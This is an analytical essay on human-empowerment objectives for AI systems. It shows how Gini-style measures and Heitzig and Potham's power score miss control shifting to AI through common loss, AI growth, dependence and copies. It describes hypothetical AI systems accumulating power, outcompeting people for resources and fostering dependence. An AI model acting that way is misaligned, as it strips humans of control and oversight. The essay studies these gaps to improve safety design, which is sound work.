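# Equal human disempowerment when power held by AI systems goes uncounted

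## What does a human-only measure of power compare?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building AI systems that keep people powerful, meaning able to reach many different goals, and that prevent this power from concentrating among a few of them. Such a system would pursue this objective instead of trying to learn and pursue what particular people want. It would act to raise a number that its designers compute from the power of individual humans. A human-only measure is a number of this kind that leaves out the power of AI systems, and the optimising agent is the AI system that acts to raise it.

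Suppose an optimising AI system does research for three equally powerful people and reports every result to all three. Some of the results are useful to them, and each can then bring about twice as many outcomes as before. The other results make sense only to the AI system, which can then bring about a thousand times as many outcomes as before. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) mentions this sort of research as a way for an AI system to gain more power than the person it is helping. On a human-only measure, the research is a clear success, because all three people are more powerful and still exactly equal. The measure would give the same result if the AI system had gained nothing. After enough repetitions, the AI system holds nearly all the power in the group, yet measured equality has remained perfect throughout.

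### Power, counted in bits

Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, whatever one's actual goals are. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, one of them with a key. The agent with the key can do more, even if it never chooses to leave.

Designers leave a person's actual goals out of the measure because an assistant that guesses them can guess wrong. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a person hemmed in by four heavy blocks and an assistant that could move them. An assistant that inferred the person's destination from a list of two candidates succeeded in every trial when the true destination was on the list, and in 55% of trials when it was not. An assistant that only tried to widen the range of states the person could reach needed no list and succeeded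 in every trial, but it took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for the assistant with the correct list.

The individual score that Heitzig and Potham use turns this idea into a number. Take a list of possible goals, and for each goal $g$ estimate $C_g$, the probability that the person would attain $g$ if she were pursuing it, discounted for delay. Her power is then

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

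Someone who can reliably bring about any one of $k$ outcomes has $C_g = 1$ for $k$ goals and 0 for the rest, which gives $\log_2 k$ bits. Two outcomes give one bit, and 1,024 give ten. A single outcome gives zero bits because she has no say in what happens.

The exponent $\zeta$ makes unreliable options count for less. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes. At $\zeta = 2$, the value Heitzig and Potham think natural, the first person has one bit of power. The second can reach any of four outcomes with probability one half, so the sum is $4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$ and her power is zero.

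Independent choices multiply a person's options, and the logarithm turns that multiplication into addition. A person who can pick any of eight destinations and, separately, any of four meals has 32 possible combinations, or $3 + 2 = 5$ bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that the score must be logarithmic if it is to add up this way and meet their other requirements. A person who falls from ten bits to five loses half her bits, but her possible outcomes drop from 1,024 to 32.

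### Empowerment as channel capacity

An older quantity goes by the name of empowerment, and it is easy to confuse with power in the sense above. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, with an agent's actions going in and later states coming out (in the original setting, the later readings of the agent's own sensors). Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

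$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \; \mathbb{I}(A; S' \mid s).$$

$\mathbb{I}$ is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the action $A$ gives about the later state $S'$. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over actions. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the distribution that reaches this maximum differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent uses to choose its actions.

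Empowerment depends on how many distinguishable results an agent can produce, however many actions lead to them. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions. If all of them have the same effect, its empowerment is zero. If 99 lead to one state and the hundredth to another, its empowerment is one bit, because the agent can make the two states equally likely by choosing the hundredth action half the time. Choosing all 100 actions equally often would generate only about 0.08 bits, which is why the definition takes the maximum over all ways of weighting the actions.

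In simple cases both quantities equal $\log_2 k$. They can differ in other cases because the channel does not include the person's goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case in which a robot can give a person a board of seven working switches while blocking her way to all four of her possible goals. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or leave the board alone, so she can produce $8^3 = 512$ different histories, which is nine bits of empowerment. If the robot instead freezes the board and clears the way, her empowerment drops to 3.7 bits, but she can attain any of the four goals with certainty. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches and leave her unable to attain any of her goals.

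They built this case to make the two quantities differ, but they also generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome counted as a possible goal. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises strictly with power. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.58. Human error widens the gap further. Adding distinct options never lowers channel capacity, but it lowers Heitzig and Potham's goal-based score once there are so many options that a fallible person starts to miss her goal. However, the goal-based score needs a list of goals and a model of how people behave, and errors in either directly affect the result.

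### From single persons to a population

A measure of power for a whole population first gives each person $h$ a score $w_h$, then combines the scores into one number, $M = F(w_1, \dots, w_n)$. Heitzig and Potham take it as an axiom that $F$ may use only the human scores as inputs.

AI systems enter the first step only as part of each person's surroundings. Whether someone can attain a goal depends on what the AI system does, just as it depends on her neighbours and the weather, so her score falls if the system blocks her way. But no $w$ represents what the AI system itself could bring about. If that capability grew a thousandfold while the $n$ human scores stayed the same, $M$ would not change.

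The second step is needed because an AI system that looks after one person can harm others without anyone intending it. Yang and colleagues trained assistants in small grid worlds to raise one user's empowerment and measured the effect on a bystander. They calculated empowerment as mutual information under the agents' actual behaviour, rather than the maximum possible. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistant lowered the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions.

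Adding up everyone's power would count the bystander's power but would not protect her. Suppose three people have 1, 4 and 9 bits of power, 14 in total. An AI system that maximised the total would cut the two weaker people to 0 and 1 bits if it could also raise the strongest to 16, because the total would rise to 17. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of their proposal, say they do not want the AI system to "concentrate power in the hands of a few". They therefore require inequality aversion, which welfare economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle. Under this principle, moving power from a stronger to a weaker person raises the measure, provided the transfer does not reverse their order.

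Any sum of a function that flattens out as power grows has this property. Square roots will do for illustration.

| Power of the three people (bits) | Total | Sum of square roots | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 9 (starting point) | 14 | 6.00 | 0.38 |
| 4, 4, 6 (strongest gives 3 bits to weakest) | 14 | 6.45 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 16 (concentration) | 17 | 5.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.5, 2, 4.5 (everyone's bits halved) | 7 | 4.24 | 0.38 |
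| 1, 1, 1 (levelling down) | 3 | 3.00 | 0 |

The transfer from the strongest person to the weakest raises the sum of roots and the concentration lowers it, as the principle requires. The strength of the aversion to inequality is a separate choice. With square roots, a large enough gain for the strongest can still outweigh the ruin of the other two. Heitzig and Potham chose a steeper function, under which taking someone's last bit outweighs any gain to another person who already has one.

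### The Gini coefficient and levelling down

The last column of the table holds a purely relative measure, familiar from income statistics. To compute the Gini coefficient for $n$ people, add up the gaps between all pairs and divide by $n$ times the total:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |w_i - w_j|}{n \sum_i w_i}.$$

For 1, 4 and 9 bits the gaps are 3, 5 and 8, so $G = 16/42 \approx 0.38$. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount. It is $(n-1)/n$ when one person has everything, which is two thirds for three people and close to 1 for a large population. UN DESA, the economic and social affairs department of the United Nations, reports income coefficients between 0.3 and 0.6 worldwide for 1981 to 2013. A lower coefficient means more equality, so an optimising agent would lower it.

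The Gini coefficient satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, but some cruder statistics do not. The World Bank's *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives the example of the 90/10 ratio, which is the income at the 90th percentile divided by the income at the 10th. Moving money from a person at the 5th percentile to a richer person at the 10th can lower this ratio, indicating less inequality even though the poorer person has lost money.

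Multiplying everyone's power by the same factor $c$ leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, because the gaps between people and the total are both multiplied by $c$, which cancels. The table shows this for $c = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and a cut to one hundredth would also give 0.38. This property is useful for incomes, since inequality should not depend on whether they are counted in euros or cents, but it also means that the coefficient cannot show how much power people have.

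A common loss need not reduce everyone's bits by the same factor, though. If each of the three people loses half her outcomes rather than half her bits, each loses one bit. That leaves them with 0, 3 and 8 bits, and the Gini coefficient rises to 0.48. The coefficient therefore responds to some common losses among unequal people. Among equal people it responds to none, and stays at 0 whether they lose half their bits or half their outcomes.

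Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains. In the last row of the table, two people have dropped to the level of the weakest and 11 of the 14 bits are gone, yet the Gini coefficient has reached its ideal value. In moral philosophy, Temkin credits Derek Parfit with naming the "levelling down objection" to the view that equality is good in itself. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) is the text of a lecture he gave in 1991. The sum of square roots avoids this objection because it rises with each person's power, so it falls to 3 in the last row. It depends on how much power the three people have as well as how they compare with one another, but like the Gini coefficient, it leaves out the power of AI systems.

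### Why designers count only humans

The measure omits AI systems' power because the safeguard is meant to address human disempowerment, which Heitzig and Potham describe as their main worry. They draw on the capability approach to welfare, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. On this view, a person's power matters because she can use it for whatever she may come to want, while an AI system's power matters only through what it does for or to people. In their model, the AI system receives no reward of its own, and its only objective is the one the designers are writing. The omission also has a practical benefit, because an AI system whose own power added to the score would have a direct reason to accumulate it.

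These are good reasons to assign no value to AI-held power, but weaker reasons to ignore it altogether, because it can still affect how secure human power is. Heitzig and Potham come close to this point in a footnote, where they call it debatable whether an AI system gaining power is a problem at all, as long as human power is also growing.

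## How can the figures stay the same while control moves to AI systems?

Ten people and one AI system each start with 4 bits of power, so each can reliably bring about any one of 16 outcomes. Five small cases distinguish several ways control can then move to AI systems.

In *common loss*, each of the ten people falls to 1 bit, a choice between two outcomes. Together they lose 30 bits, and the AI system gains 30, rising to 34. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe an economic version of this, which they call absolute disempowerment. In their scenario, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy looks wealthy.

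In *AI growth*, each person keeps 4 bits while the AI system rises to 40. Nobody can do less than before, but the people's share falls from 40 of 44 bits to 40 of 80. In the economic version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms while AI systems control a growing share of resources and decisions, and rapid economic growth can hide the change. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation as one of three extreme outcomes, and note that it could happen while people survive and prosper.

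In *AI-dependent power*, each person still has 4 bits, but 3 of them exist only while the AI system helps. If it stops, the people have 1 bit each and the AI system has 34, the same as in common loss.

The numbers in *One owner* are the same as in AI growth, but the AI system obeys one of the ten people. Something like *One owner* may come before AI growth. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose power when they use language models, argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents.

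In *many copies*, the people again keep 4 bits each, and ten copies of the AI system hold 4 bits each instead of one system holding 40. Kulveit and colleagues point out that making another copy of an AI system takes only computing resources, while training a human expert takes years.

### When bits add up

All five cases assume that the bits of different holders add up. Heitzig and Potham require of their score only that one person's bits add up across parts of her life that do not affect each other. Different people's bits add up if each person's 16 outcomes concern a matter that nobody else can affect. Ten such people can produce $16^{10} = 2^{40}$ combinations of outcomes, which is 40 bits. On this assumption, the AI system in AI growth has as many options as all ten people combined, about 1.1 trillion.

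The sum can be too high when people control the same thing. Two people who share a thermostat with 16 settings each have 4 bits as long as the other leaves it alone. The sum is 8 bits, but together they can still produce only 16 settings, which is 4 bits. The sum can also be too low. If a vault opens only when two people turn their keys together, each has 0 bits because neither can open it alone, but together they have 1 bit because they can choose whether it opens. Heitzig and Potham mention scoring whole groups of people by what they can achieve together, an alternative that would handle the vault.

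Most matters in a real society overlap, so totals like these are only illustrations. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about their comparison of AI systems' capabilities with society's capacity to control them, since neither has an agreed numerical scale.

The assumption also makes AI growth a mild case, because it means that the AI system uses its 40 bits on matters that don't affect the people's own. If the AI system could interfere with their choices, they would keep their 4 bits only as long as it didn't interfere, and the case would become AI-dependent power. In AI-dependent power, the people's 40 bits and the AI system's 34 can't be added, because the two figures share 30 bits. Those 30 bits are a single capability, which the people use while the help lasts and the AI system could redirect to other purposes.

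### The figures before any repair

| Case | Each person (bits) | AI systems (bits) | Gini coefficient among people | Total human power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Common loss | 1 | 34 | 0 | 10 |
| AI growth | 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| AI-dependent power | 4 (1 without help) | 34 if it stops helping | 0 | 40 |
| One owner | 4 | 40, at one person's command | 0 | 40 |
| Many copies | 4 | 10 copies with 4 each | 0 | 40 |

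The Gini coefficient is 0 in every row, and total human power changes only in common loss. The sum of square roots, which is higher when power is greater or more equally shared, falls from 20 to 10 in common loss and stays at 20 in the other four cases. Three separate mechanisms produce these results, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### A relative measure cancels a common fall

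In common loss, the denominator of the Gini coefficient (the number of people times their total power) falls from 400 to 100, but the gaps between people's scores are 0 before and after, so the coefficient stays at 0. It would stay at 0 however small the equal scores became, unless everyone had exactly 0 bits. The coefficient would then be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

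The coefficient also stays the same when people start with unequal power and all lose the same fraction of it. If five people have 6 bits each and the other five have 2 each, and everyone then loses three quarters of their bits, the coefficient is 0.25 both before and after.

Measuring absolute gaps instead of ratios makes the problem worse. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin compares a situation where some people are at level 2,000 and others at 1,000 with one where the levels are 20 and 10. The ratio is the same, but he finds it hard to deny that the first situation is worse from an egalitarian point of view, because its gap is 1,000 rather than 10. A measure of power based on absolute gaps would count the proportional cut as a large improvement, since the gap between the two groups falls from 4 bits to 1. An AI system acting to lower this measure would have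 a reason to make the cut.

This mechanism affects only measures that compare people with one another. Total human power still shows the loss, because it falls from 40 to 10.

### AI-held power has no entry

Watching the total does not help with AI growth. A human-only measure is some function $F$ of the ten human scores, and those scores are the same before and after:

$$M_{\text{before}} = F(4, 4, \dots, 4) = M_{\text{after}}.$$

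This holds for every $F$. Designers could make the measure penalize inequality more, set a minimum for the weakest person or give some people more weight, and the result would not change, because each of these is another way of combining the same ten numbers.

Leaving out the AI system's entry also matters in common loss, where the human total falls, because a human-only measure shows that people have lost power but not whether anyone else has gained it. A drought that left each person with 1 bit and the AI system with its original 4 would produce the same ten human scores, and so the same value of any such measure. People may be able to rebuild after the drought, but after common loss they would have to rebuild alongside an AI system that has 34 bits and may compete with them for the same resources.

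Economic statistics have a similar gap. They usually split national income between labour and capital, so income that AI systems generate does not appear separately. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring the AI share of GDP as its own category.

The ten human scores omit both the number of AI systems and their power. Neither one system with 40 bits nor ten copies with 4 bits each would appear in them. The difference between these cases matters only once a measure includes AI systems, because each copy then looks no more powerful than a person, even if all ten act together.

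The result is less secure when one person owns the AI system, because it depends on how the measure scores her. Here, her score covers what she can do herself but not what she could order the AI system to do. If the measure included the results of her possible orders, her score would rise well above 4, and the Gini coefficient would rise too. To include them, the measure would need a list of goals that covers those only the AI system can achieve, and a model of her behaviour in which she gives the necessary orders. A measure built from what people ordinarily do could easily lack both. All ten scores would then stay at 4, even though the AI system made her far more powerful than the other nine people.

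### Human power depends on what the AI system does

AI-dependent power would escape even a designer who watched every person's score separately. The reason lies in how Heitzig and Potham estimate a person's chance of attaining a goal $g$. The chance is 1 once she has attained it. Before that, unless the process has ended, it is

$$C_g(s) = \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \pi_h(g),\, \pi_{-h},\, \pi_r} \, C_g(s').$$

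Here $s$ is the present state of the world, $s'$ is the next one, and $\gamma$ is a discount for delay. The average over next states depends on how she behaves when she pursues $g$, how other people behave, and how the AI system behaves, written $\pi_r$. Her score therefore measures what she can achieve if the AI system behaves as the model predicts.

Suppose an AI system runs the only transport in a town. A resident can ride to any of 16 places but can walk to only two of them. Leaving out the discount, she can attain 16 goals with certainty while the service runs, which gives her a score of 4 bits. If the AI system refuses to carry her, her score falls to 1 bit, even if neither she nor the town has changed. The score of 4 is accurate as long as the service continues, but the AI system decides whether it does.

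Allowing for a chance that the AI system will stop helping changes the score less than one might expect. If it stops with probability $q$, and unreliable options count for less at the rate $\zeta = 2$ that Heitzig and Potham favour, her power is

$$I = \log_2\left(2 + 14(1-q)^2\right).$$

A 10% chance of losing the service lowers her score from 4 bits to 3.74, and a 50% chance lowers it to 2.46. It falls to 1 only when the loss is certain. If the optimising agent runs the service itself, the prediction in the formula is about its own behaviour, so an agent that plans to keep helping would set $q$ to 0 and score her at the full 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest including a chance that the AI system breaks down, to discourage dependence on it, but only as an optional addition.

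Computing each score twice, with and without the AI system's help, measures dependence more directly. Heitzig and Potham do this in a model of an AI system that a person can pause. The person has more power while the system is active than while it is paused (100 bits and 90 bits in one simulation). For the people in AI-dependent power, the values are 4 and 1, so each would lose three quarters of her bits without the AI system, while the person in the simulation would lose a tenth.

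Dependence also has to be hard to escape before it gives an AI system much control. People rely on power stations and hospitals without giving those who run them control over everything else. Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may still make the important decisions, replace the system or change the arrangement. The idea of AI-dependent power rests on the assumption that no replacement exists. If a second transport service could start tomorrow, the resident would depend on the first for only a day.

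A version of this case could arise without any AI system deciding to withdraw its help. Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens if AI systems replace human labour and governments support their citizens from the wealth that AI generates. Citizens might have as much to spend as before, but they would depend on payments from the state, which would gain leverage over them and no longer need their taxes. A measure of only what people could buy would show no change.

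### The contrast with levelling down

Common loss resembles levelling down, since people become less powerful and a measure of equality does not get worse. It differs in that people start out equal and every bit they lose goes to the AI system. In ordinary levelling down, people start out unequal and nobody gains, as when three people with 1, 4 and 9 bits all end up with 1.

An AI system that acted to lower the Gini coefficient would have a reason to cause ordinary levelling down, because levelling down lowers the coefficient. It would have no reason to cause or prevent common loss, which leaves the coefficient at 0. If common loss were a side effect of something else the system was doing, a measure of equality alone would not discourage it.

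No person loses anything in AI growth, so it does not involve levelling down, and this limits how much the philosophical debate can help. Parfit (2012) asks whether it would be in one way better if everyone suffered a misfortune that left them all equally badly off. Some egalitarians say it would, but that the outcome would still be worse overall. Parfit rejects this defence because he thinks a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better in some respect. Both sides know how much each person has lost, and they disagree about what the resulting equality is worth. A designer could therefore protect against levelling down by weighing how much power people have as well as how equally they share it, which would also catch common loss. In AI growth, the human scores contain no loss to weigh, whatever value the designer places on equality.

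## What does the most developed human-power objective leave out?

Heitzig and Potham's objective is a harder test than the Gini coefficient because it depends on how much power people have as well as how evenly they share it. They posted a first version in July 2025. The August 2026 version keeps nearly the same formulas but derives most of them from axioms. In both versions, they aim to make AI systems "manage the power balance between humans and AI agents in a desirable way", but none of the formulas includes the power of an AI agent.

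### From one goal to one action

The objective leads from a person's possible goals to the AI system's choice of action in five steps.

| Quantity | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | one person's chance of attaining one goal | probability of attaining it, discounted for delay |
| $I$ | one person's power | $\log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\zeta}$ |
| $P$ | the present power of all people together | $-\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$ |
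| $L$ | their power over the long term | $-\log_2 \mathbb{E}[D^{\rho}]$, where $D = \sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma_r^{j}\, 2^{-\eta P_j}$ and $P_j$ is the value of $P$ after $j$ steps |
| $\pi_r(a)$ | probability that the AI system takes action $a$ | proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the long-term score it expects after $a$ |

A goal is a set of world states, and a person attains it once the world is in one of them. If each step of delay multiplies her chance by 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in ten steps has $C = 0.90$. The axioms for $C$ leave the exact form of the discounting open, so Heitzig and Potham pragmatically chose the simplest formula that fits.

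With 16 such goals and $\zeta = 2$, her individual power is 3.71 bits, while without the delay it would be 4. They favour $\zeta = 2$ partly because it makes the scale symmetric around zero. A person has $\log_2 k$ bits if she chooses among $k$ outcomes herself, and $-\log_2 k$ bits if pure chance picks the outcome.

Measured power also depends on which goals the designer lists. If a designer lists 16 kinds of breakfast but only two medical treatments, a free choice of breakfast counts for 4 bits and a free choice of treatment for 1. Heitzig and Potham mention this sort of distortion and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The result would then depend on how finely the designer divides the world into states.

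### One score for the whole population

The parameter $\xi$ in the formula for $P$ sets how strongly $P$ penalizes inequality. Heitzig and Potham set it to 1 in the 2025 version and require only that it be positive in the 2026 version. At $\xi = 1$, each person adds one divided by her number of outcomes to the sum, so someone with 16 outcomes adds 1/16 and someone with two adds 1/2. The sum therefore measures disempowerment, and the minus sign in front of the logarithm makes $P$ rise as the sum shrinks.

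The weakest people dominate this sum. If three people have 1, 4 and 9 bits of power, the person with 1 bit contributes 89% of the sum. Giving that person one more bit raises $P$ by 0.84, while giving the strongest person one more bit raises it by 0.0025. $P$ can never exceed $\xi$ times the power of the weakest person, however powerful the others become.

| Power of the three people (bits) | Total | $P$ at $\xi = 1$ |
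|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 9 (starting point) | 14 | 0.83 |
| 4, 4, 6 (strongest gives 3 bits to weakest) | 14 | 2.83 |
| 0, 1, 16 (concentration) | 17 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1 (levelling down) | 3 | −0.58 |

Levelling down lowers $P$, so an AI system that maximised $P$ would have no reason to cause it. The last two rows have almost the same $P$, but before rounding the levelled-down group scores very slightly higher, even though it has 3 bits in total and the other group has 17. The sum of square roots is higher for the other group, at 5 against 3.

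### What the axioms contribute

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for $P$ from nine axioms, numbered P0 to P8. P0, which they call individualism, lets $P$ depend only on the power scores of individual humans. Under P1, it doesn't matter which person has which score. Under P2, $P$ rises whenever one person gains power and nobody else's power changes. Under P3, if a person's power is the same in two situations, its level doesn't affect which situation ranks higher.

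P4, or disempowerment focus, is less familiar from welfare economics. It requires $P$ to stay the same when someone with unlimited power joins the group. Together with the earlier axioms, it implies that $P$ depends on a sum with one term per person, and that each term approaches zero as that person's power grows. Heitzig and Potham want this so that people who already have everything carry no weight. As a side effect, $P$ falls when anyone with limited power joins the group. For example, $P$ is one bit lower for twenty people with 4 bits of power each than for ten such people. The AI system cannot exploit this by changing who is in the group, because their model fixes the set of people, but they expect problems of population ethics in very large applications.

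P5 considers what happens when everyone's chances of attaining every goal shrink by the same factor. If one situation ranks above another, it must still do so after both have shrunk in this way. P5 leaves three candidates for the term that each person contributes:

$$2^{\xi I}, \qquad I, \qquad -2^{-\xi I}.$$

P6, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires each further bit to add less than the one before, and only $-2^{-\xi I}$ has this property. P7 requires that some losses to one person be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. This rules out $2^{\xi I}$ and $I$, because both grow without limit. Heitzig and Potham therefore need only one of P6 and P7 for their proof. P4 would have been enough without either, since a term that grows without limit cannot approach zero. P8 fixes the logarithm outside the sum by requiring that one person's power add up across independent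 parts of her life.

P5 resembles the property that keeps the Gini coefficient constant when everyone loses the same fraction, but P5 preserves only the ranking of situations. The value of $P$ still changes. If $\zeta = 2$ and everyone's chances halve, each person loses two bits and $P$ falls by $2\xi$.

### How far the protection of the weak goes

Suppose two people have 16 outcomes each and one of them drops to eight. At $\xi = 1$, the sum before the loss was $\tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{1}{8}$. After the loss, the person with eight outcomes contributes $\tfrac{1}{8}$ alone, so no gain to the other person can restore the original sum, which is the situation P7 describes. Another person's gains can offset smaller losses. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham calculate that two extra outcomes for an equally powerful person can make up for the loss of one, as can five extra outcomes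 for someone with twice as many.

They wanted the strongest protection for a person's last bit, and they link it to the idea of minimal individual rights in welfare theory. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham state the protection as Corollary 4.1. Suppose one person falls from 1 bit to 0 while $k$ others, who also had 1 bit each, gain power. If

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1,$$

no gain to the others can make up for the loss, however large it is.

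They acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality might seem extreme. At $\xi = 1$, though, the inequality holds only for $k = 1$, so gains to two other people can justify taking someone's last bit. Three people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3, the sum falls to $1 + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8} = 1.25$, and $P$ rises. Protecting each member of a group of ten against gains to all the others requires $\xi$ to be at least 3.32. For a population of eight billion, $\xi$ would have to be about 33.

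### Three cases under this score

For ten equally powerful people, $P$ simplifies to $\xi I - \log_2 10$, or $I - 3.32$ at $\xi = 1$.

| Case | Each person (bits) | Sum over people | $P$ at $\xi = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| Common loss | 1 | 5 | −2.32 |
| AI growth | 4 | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| AI-dependent power | 4 (1 without help) | 0.625 | 0.68 |

The score falls by 3 in common loss, where the Gini coefficient did not change. Even if people start out unequal, $P$ falls by exactly $\xi d$ whenever everyone loses $d$ bits, because every term in the sum grows by the same factor. P2 alone guarantees that $P$ falls by some amount, since it makes each person's loss lower the total.

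In AI growth and AI-dependent power, $P$ stays at 0.68. A higher $\xi$ would only enlarge the drop in common loss, to $3\xi$.

Under P0 and P2 together, suppose one of the ten people gains a hundredth of a bit while the AI system goes from 4 bits to 4 million. $P$ rises from 0.678 to 0.679, so the objective ranks this outcome above one in which nothing changes.

### How the present score guides action

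An AI system that follows the objective considers the future as well as the present. In the formula for $L$, the quantity $2^{-\eta P}$ is large when people have little power. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ gives later moments less weight, $\eta$ sets the aversion to power that varies over time, and $\rho$ sets the aversion to uncertainty. Suppose only one future moment matters, and $P$ will then be either 0 or 4 with equal probability. With $\eta = \rho = 1$, the AI system values this gamble at 0.91, less than half the average $P$ of 2.

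In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham had no separate parameter for uncertainty and took an ordinary average of discounted rewards. That average ranks situations exactly as $L$ does at $\rho = 1$, so the scores in the table bear on both versions. If $P$ stays constant over a very long horizon, then at $\rho = 1$

$$L \approx \eta P + \log_2(1 - \gamma_r).$$

The second term is the same in every case. A permanent common loss therefore lowers $L$ by $3\eta$, while AI growth leaves $L$ unchanged as long as people also keep their power in the future.

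The AI system follows a soft policy, which makes higher-scoring actions more likely but not certain. At $\beta_r = 5$, the value Heitzig and Potham used in a small simulation for the 2025 version, an action that scores one bit higher is 32 times as likely. Let $\eta = 1$, and suppose the AI system can either leave the ten people as they are or cause a permanent common loss. It would choose common loss about once in 33,000 decisions. If it could instead either leave things as they are or cause AI growth, the two options would have the same score, and it would choose AI growth half the time.

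Heitzig and Potham prefer a soft policy because the AI system's model of the world may be wrong, and because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. An AI system that maximised the measure might push those aspects to extremes. The soft policy limits how hard the system pushes for a high score, which helps when a harmful action appears slightly better than it is. It doesn't protect against AI growth, because choosing that outcome neither raises nor lowers the system's score.

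### Where AI-held power drops out

The result in AI growth comes from P0, which excludes AI systems from $P$. No later step can bring them back, because another axiom makes the score of a whole course of events depend only on the values $P$ takes along the way. A further axiom makes $L$ depend only on the probabilities of those scores, and the policy depends only on $L$. To make the AI system's choices respond directly to its own power, a designer would have to give up P0 or add something outside this chain.

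Heitzig and Potham chose to combine power across people first, rather than add up each person's power over her lifetime and then combine the lifetimes. They did so partly because this gives a present total for humanity, $P$, which they think is useful for reasoning about "humanity-vs-AI power balances". $P$ could serve as the human side of such a comparison, but the objective contains no AI side, and the AI system never makes the comparison.

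AI-held power can still affect $L$ indirectly. If the optimising agent's world model predicts that another AI system will use its 40 bits to take away people's options next year, the future values of $P$ are lower, and so is $L$ today. The agent then has a reason to stop that system from growing. This is an advantage over a measure that covers only the present, and it supports the view that AI-held power matters only through its effects on people.

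The argument is weaker for the agent's own power. Once the agent has grown to 40 bits, what happens to people depends on what it does, and the agent predicts that it will keep following a policy that favours high values of $L$. It therefore predicts that its own growth will be harmless, unless the designers include a chance that it will fail or become corrupted. The prediction also relies on the agent's world model. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, especially of human behaviour, and call for independent teams to look for such faults.

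The 2026 version also leaves open how much one person can influence what others can attain. This question becomes important when one person commands a powerful AI system.

### Where dependence drops out

From the first step of its chain, the objective fails to distinguish power that depends on an AI system from power that doesn't. Axiom C1 lets $C$ depend only on the probabilities of future events, given how the person, other people and the AI system will behave. For example, every resident of two towns might be able to reach 16 places. In one town the residents drive their own cars, and in the other an AI system carries them and will keep doing so. If the journeys take equally long, residents of both towns have the same chance of reaching each place, so C1 requires $C$ to be the same for both, and $I$ and $P$ are then the same too.

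The towns differ in what would happen if the AI system behaved differently, and C1 excludes that information. If designers scored the ten people in AI-dependent power assuming that the AI system refuses to help, $P$ would be −2.32, the same as in common loss.

The 2025 version includes a worst-case assumption about the AI system, but it does not fill this gap because it affects a person's power score only through the prediction of her behaviour. To make that prediction, Heitzig and Potham assume that she expects the AI system to take whichever action is worst for her goal, apart from actions it has publicly ruled out. They then calculate her power by combining her predicted behaviour with the AI system's actual policy. They include the assumption to give the AI system a reason to make binding commitments that people can rely on, and do not claim that it is realistic.

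In one of their examples, an AI system can perform task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the system commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, she can get whichever task she wants and has 1 bit of power. If it simply performs one of the tasks, she has 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but makes no commitment, she has to allow for the wrong response to either one. Neither button then seems better, so in the model she presses one at random and gets the task she wants half the time. At $\zeta = 2$ this gives her −1 bit, so the AI system scores best by making the commitment.

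The same reasoning applies to the resident in the earlier transport example, who can walk to only two of her 16 places. Without a commitment, she expects a refusal, so every way of reaching a distant place seems equally hopeless. If she has no habits to guide her, the model predicts a random choice among her two walks and 14 possible rides. She reaches any given distant place with probability 1/16, and her power is

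$$I = \log_2\left(2 + \tfrac{14}{256}\right) \approx 1.04 \text{ bits}.$$

This is close to the 1 bit she would have without the service, so the 2025 version can detect some dependence, but only when the person's pessimism changes her behaviour. If a ride were her best option even under the worst assumption, she would take it, and her score would again reflect the AI system's actual policy.

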